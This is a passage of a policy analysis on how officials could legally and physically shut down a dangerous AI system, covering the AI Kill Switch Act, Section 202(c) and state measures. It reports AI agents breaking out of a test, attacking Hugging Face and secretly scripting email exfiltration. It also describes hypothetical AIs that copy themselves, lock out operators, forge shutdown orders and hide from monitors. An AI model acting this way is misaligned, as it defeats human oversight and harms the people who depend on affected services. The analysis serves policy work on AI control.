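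Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) describes the problem as mainly legal. Grid rules don't account for the possibility that officials might urgently need to disconnect an industrial site, or that activity inside one might hurt people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the AI agent might have copied itself to another site.

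The federal government does have an emergency power over electricity, but it is meant for dealing with shortages, not for shutting down AI systems. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary compel companies to generate electricity or connect to each other in an emergency, according to the law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026). The Energy Department's regulations define an emergency as an unexpected shortage of electricity. The 2026 orders that let grid operators move data centres onto their own generators were issued under this section. By July, Spotlight PA (2026) had counted six such authorisations for PJM since May.

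An agent extorting money from hospitals doesn't cause an electricity shortage, but one disabling power plants might, which would give the government a better argument for using Section 202(c) against the data centre running it. Even then, the government would be stretching a power that a court has just narrowed. In a decision that Benesch described in November 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open. The court held that Section 202(c) is a last resort for immediate threats to the grid's reliability. The case did not involve AI, but it makes creative uses of the section riskier.

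Despite the finding about electricity, officials may have other quick legal ways to stop a rack. Police with a criminal warrant to seize the servers would shut them down by carrying them out of the building, which requires no authority over the power supply. An operator that believed the police might also switch off the rack voluntarily, if its contract allowed that. Colgan and colleagues say that when private firms won't act, the realistic route is through the courts. But as in the Virginia example, the police would first need evidence that led them to the right rack.

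### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to a company if:

- it runs an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing;
- it offers that system to others, for example as an online service; and
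- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Companies covered by the law would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, block particular accounts, cut off all users and shut the system down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it.

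In an emergency, the Secretary could order a company to take any of these actions, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

1. Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
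3. The system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance, visiting the site if necessary. Because the company would keep the weights, the order would pause the model rather than destroy it.

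Lieu argues that the bill is needed because the government had to improvise in June. He calls the export-control directive a blunt trade instrument that offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the June directive and the July attack on Hugging Face.

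The text doesn't fully support that claim. In June, the government acted before a catastrophic cyber incident had happened, because it thought the safeguards on Anthropic's models were too weak to prevent one. The bill would require the Secretary to find that an incident had already occurred, so the new power might not have been available.

The bill might not cover the July attack, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke out. The government could argue that the attack happened outside the test, because Hugging Face's live systems were not part of it. This is probably the better reading, but a company facing a shutdown order would have a strong incentive to dispute it.

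The fines could also be too small to matter to the companies with the most powerful models. A company that violated the emergency provisions would owe up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. At the $500 million threshold, a company earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so defying an order would make no financial sense. A company with $7.3 billion a year in revenue earns $20 million a day, and any company above that could lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company would find it much harder to defy a court order.

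### Which measures reach the hardware

The AI Kill Switch Act would place duties on the company that offers a model, not on the building's operator or the utility. Officials could inspect a site to check compliance, but the bill wouldn't let them order the building's operator to switch off a rack. In the colocation scenario, the mid-sized firm would probably fall below the revenue threshold. The developer might meet it, but couldn't carry out an order because it doesn't control the agent. The bill might still help if it led developers to build a remote off-switch into any model they license. The bill doesn't make clear whether a copy that another firm has adapted still counts as the developer's technology.

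Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

Moran has separately introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days to report dangerous abilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. For the most serious incidents, the department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress. These reports would help officials learn from incidents, but a seven-day deadline would not have helped anyone stop the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days.

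California is at an earlier stage. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that sets up a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide but doesn't yet require companies to do anything. According to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), the panel must consider a kill switch for advanced AI systems and study how one might work. Nearly two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a state bill that would have required AI companies to provide kill switches.

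A Texas law enacted in June 2025 directs regulators to set standards for disconnecting large electricity users, including data centres, during grid emergencies, according to Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers*. Officials couldn't rely on it to stop a dangerous model while the grid was working normally. But it should lead to practical arrangements for disconnecting large sites, which another law could let officials use in an AI emergency. Many sites would still keep running on generators after being disconnected.

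| Measure | Who has to act | When it applies | Does it reach hardware? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies | After a covered incident | Only through the company | Introduced in July; stalled as of 20 September |
| California's executive order | A panel of experts | No emergency power yet | No | Issued on 18 September |
| Texas law on large electricity users | Regulators, then large users and those who supply them | Grid emergency | Yes | Enacted in June 2025 |
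| Section 202(c) | Companies that generate or carry electricity | Electricity emergency | Yes | In force, but an appeals court has read it narrowly |

None of the four would clearly let an official order a building operator to switch off one rack because of what an AI system on it was doing. Such a power would be the most useful one in the colocation scenario, and using it would disturb fewer people than anything a utility could do.

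### Objections to compulsory shutdown

Shutting down an AI system could harm people who depend on it or on other services in the same building. If the system sorts patients' messages for several clinics, the clinics lose the service whether officials stop the process, the model or the whole site. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act reply that the response would be graduated. Lieu describes the principle as restricting a system first and shutting it down only if lesser measures would not work. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and could consider requiring companies to move essential users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

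This works well for a model that a company controls. The company could block a few suspicious accounts and leave the clinics connected, though returning to an earlier version might not help if it has the same fault. It works less well for a facility, because a utility can't slow down or spare individual tenants. Anyone designing an authority to disconnect buildings would therefore need to know in advance which ones serve hospitals. The emergency orders of July 2026 exempted hospitals themselves, but a hospital's records may be on a server in someone else's data centre.

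Officials might also abuse the power, for example to punish a company that had criticised the government. Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when this would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names the person who would decide, but its definition of an incident is very broad, because a loss-of-control scenario requires no minimum amount of harm. On 18 November, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. If an agent did this outside a test, it could count as pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

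The bill has some protection against abuse. The Secretary must keep the order proportionate and report it to Congress. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to the D.C. Circuit. But the Secretary who issued the order also decides whether to reconsider it, and if five days pass without a reply, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force throughout. A stronger safeguard would be for the order to take effect immediately but expire after, say, three days unless a judge extended it. The government could still act quickly, and somebody independent would examine the evidence before the company had lost much business.

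An attacker might try to use the switch or disable it. A hostile government that gained control of the switch could shut down a model that thousands of businesses relied on. An AI system might block the shutdown command. The Washington Examiner article that opposes the bill opens with an imaginary AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. In that scenario, a command sent over the network would probably fail because the company would no longer control the servers that had to carry it out.

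Lieu points out that factories, subways and jet skis have kill switches. However, a factory worker can press a stop button on the machine itself, where no hacker can interfere, while a company needs a network to stop a model that runs in several data centres at once. Physical shutdown has the advantage that an engineer can open a breaker by hand even if the passwords have been compromised. This is slower, and an agent could still deceive the engineer with a forged order to cut the power or restore it. The operator would need a way to confirm each order that didn't depend on the affected company's systems, such as a telephone number agreed in advance.

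The hardest objection to answer is that copies of a system may be running in other countries. An American order can stop copies abroad if an American company controls them, because the company can shut them down from the United States. An order to the developer can therefore reach further than an order to a utility, but neither can stop a stolen copy on a server in a country that won't help. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary investigate abroad where the law allows it, but it couldn't give American officials authority over a building in another country.

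*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that controls on energy would be imperfect but would fail for partly different reasons from controls on software, AI companies, cloud providers or chips. Suppose software controls failed in 10 out of 100 emergencies, and cutting the power would work in three of those ten. Officials would then fail seven times instead of ten. However, cutting the power wouldn't help in cases where both methods fail because a copy of the system is running abroad.

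The remaining options for stopping an AI system that had already spread around the world are extreme. A preliminary RAND paper by Michael Vermeer examines three. One is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which a nuclear explosion far above the ground damages electronics over a wide area. The others are shutting down the global internet and using specialised AI tools against the rogue system. The pulse and the internet shutdown would harm hospitals far more than switching off a data centre would, so a government could justify them only if it expected the AI system to do even greater harm.

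In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, the paper recommends investing now in resilience, so that an AI system would have fewer ways to attack. For example, a hospital with a well-protected network would be harder for an agent to break into, wherever the agent's hardware was.
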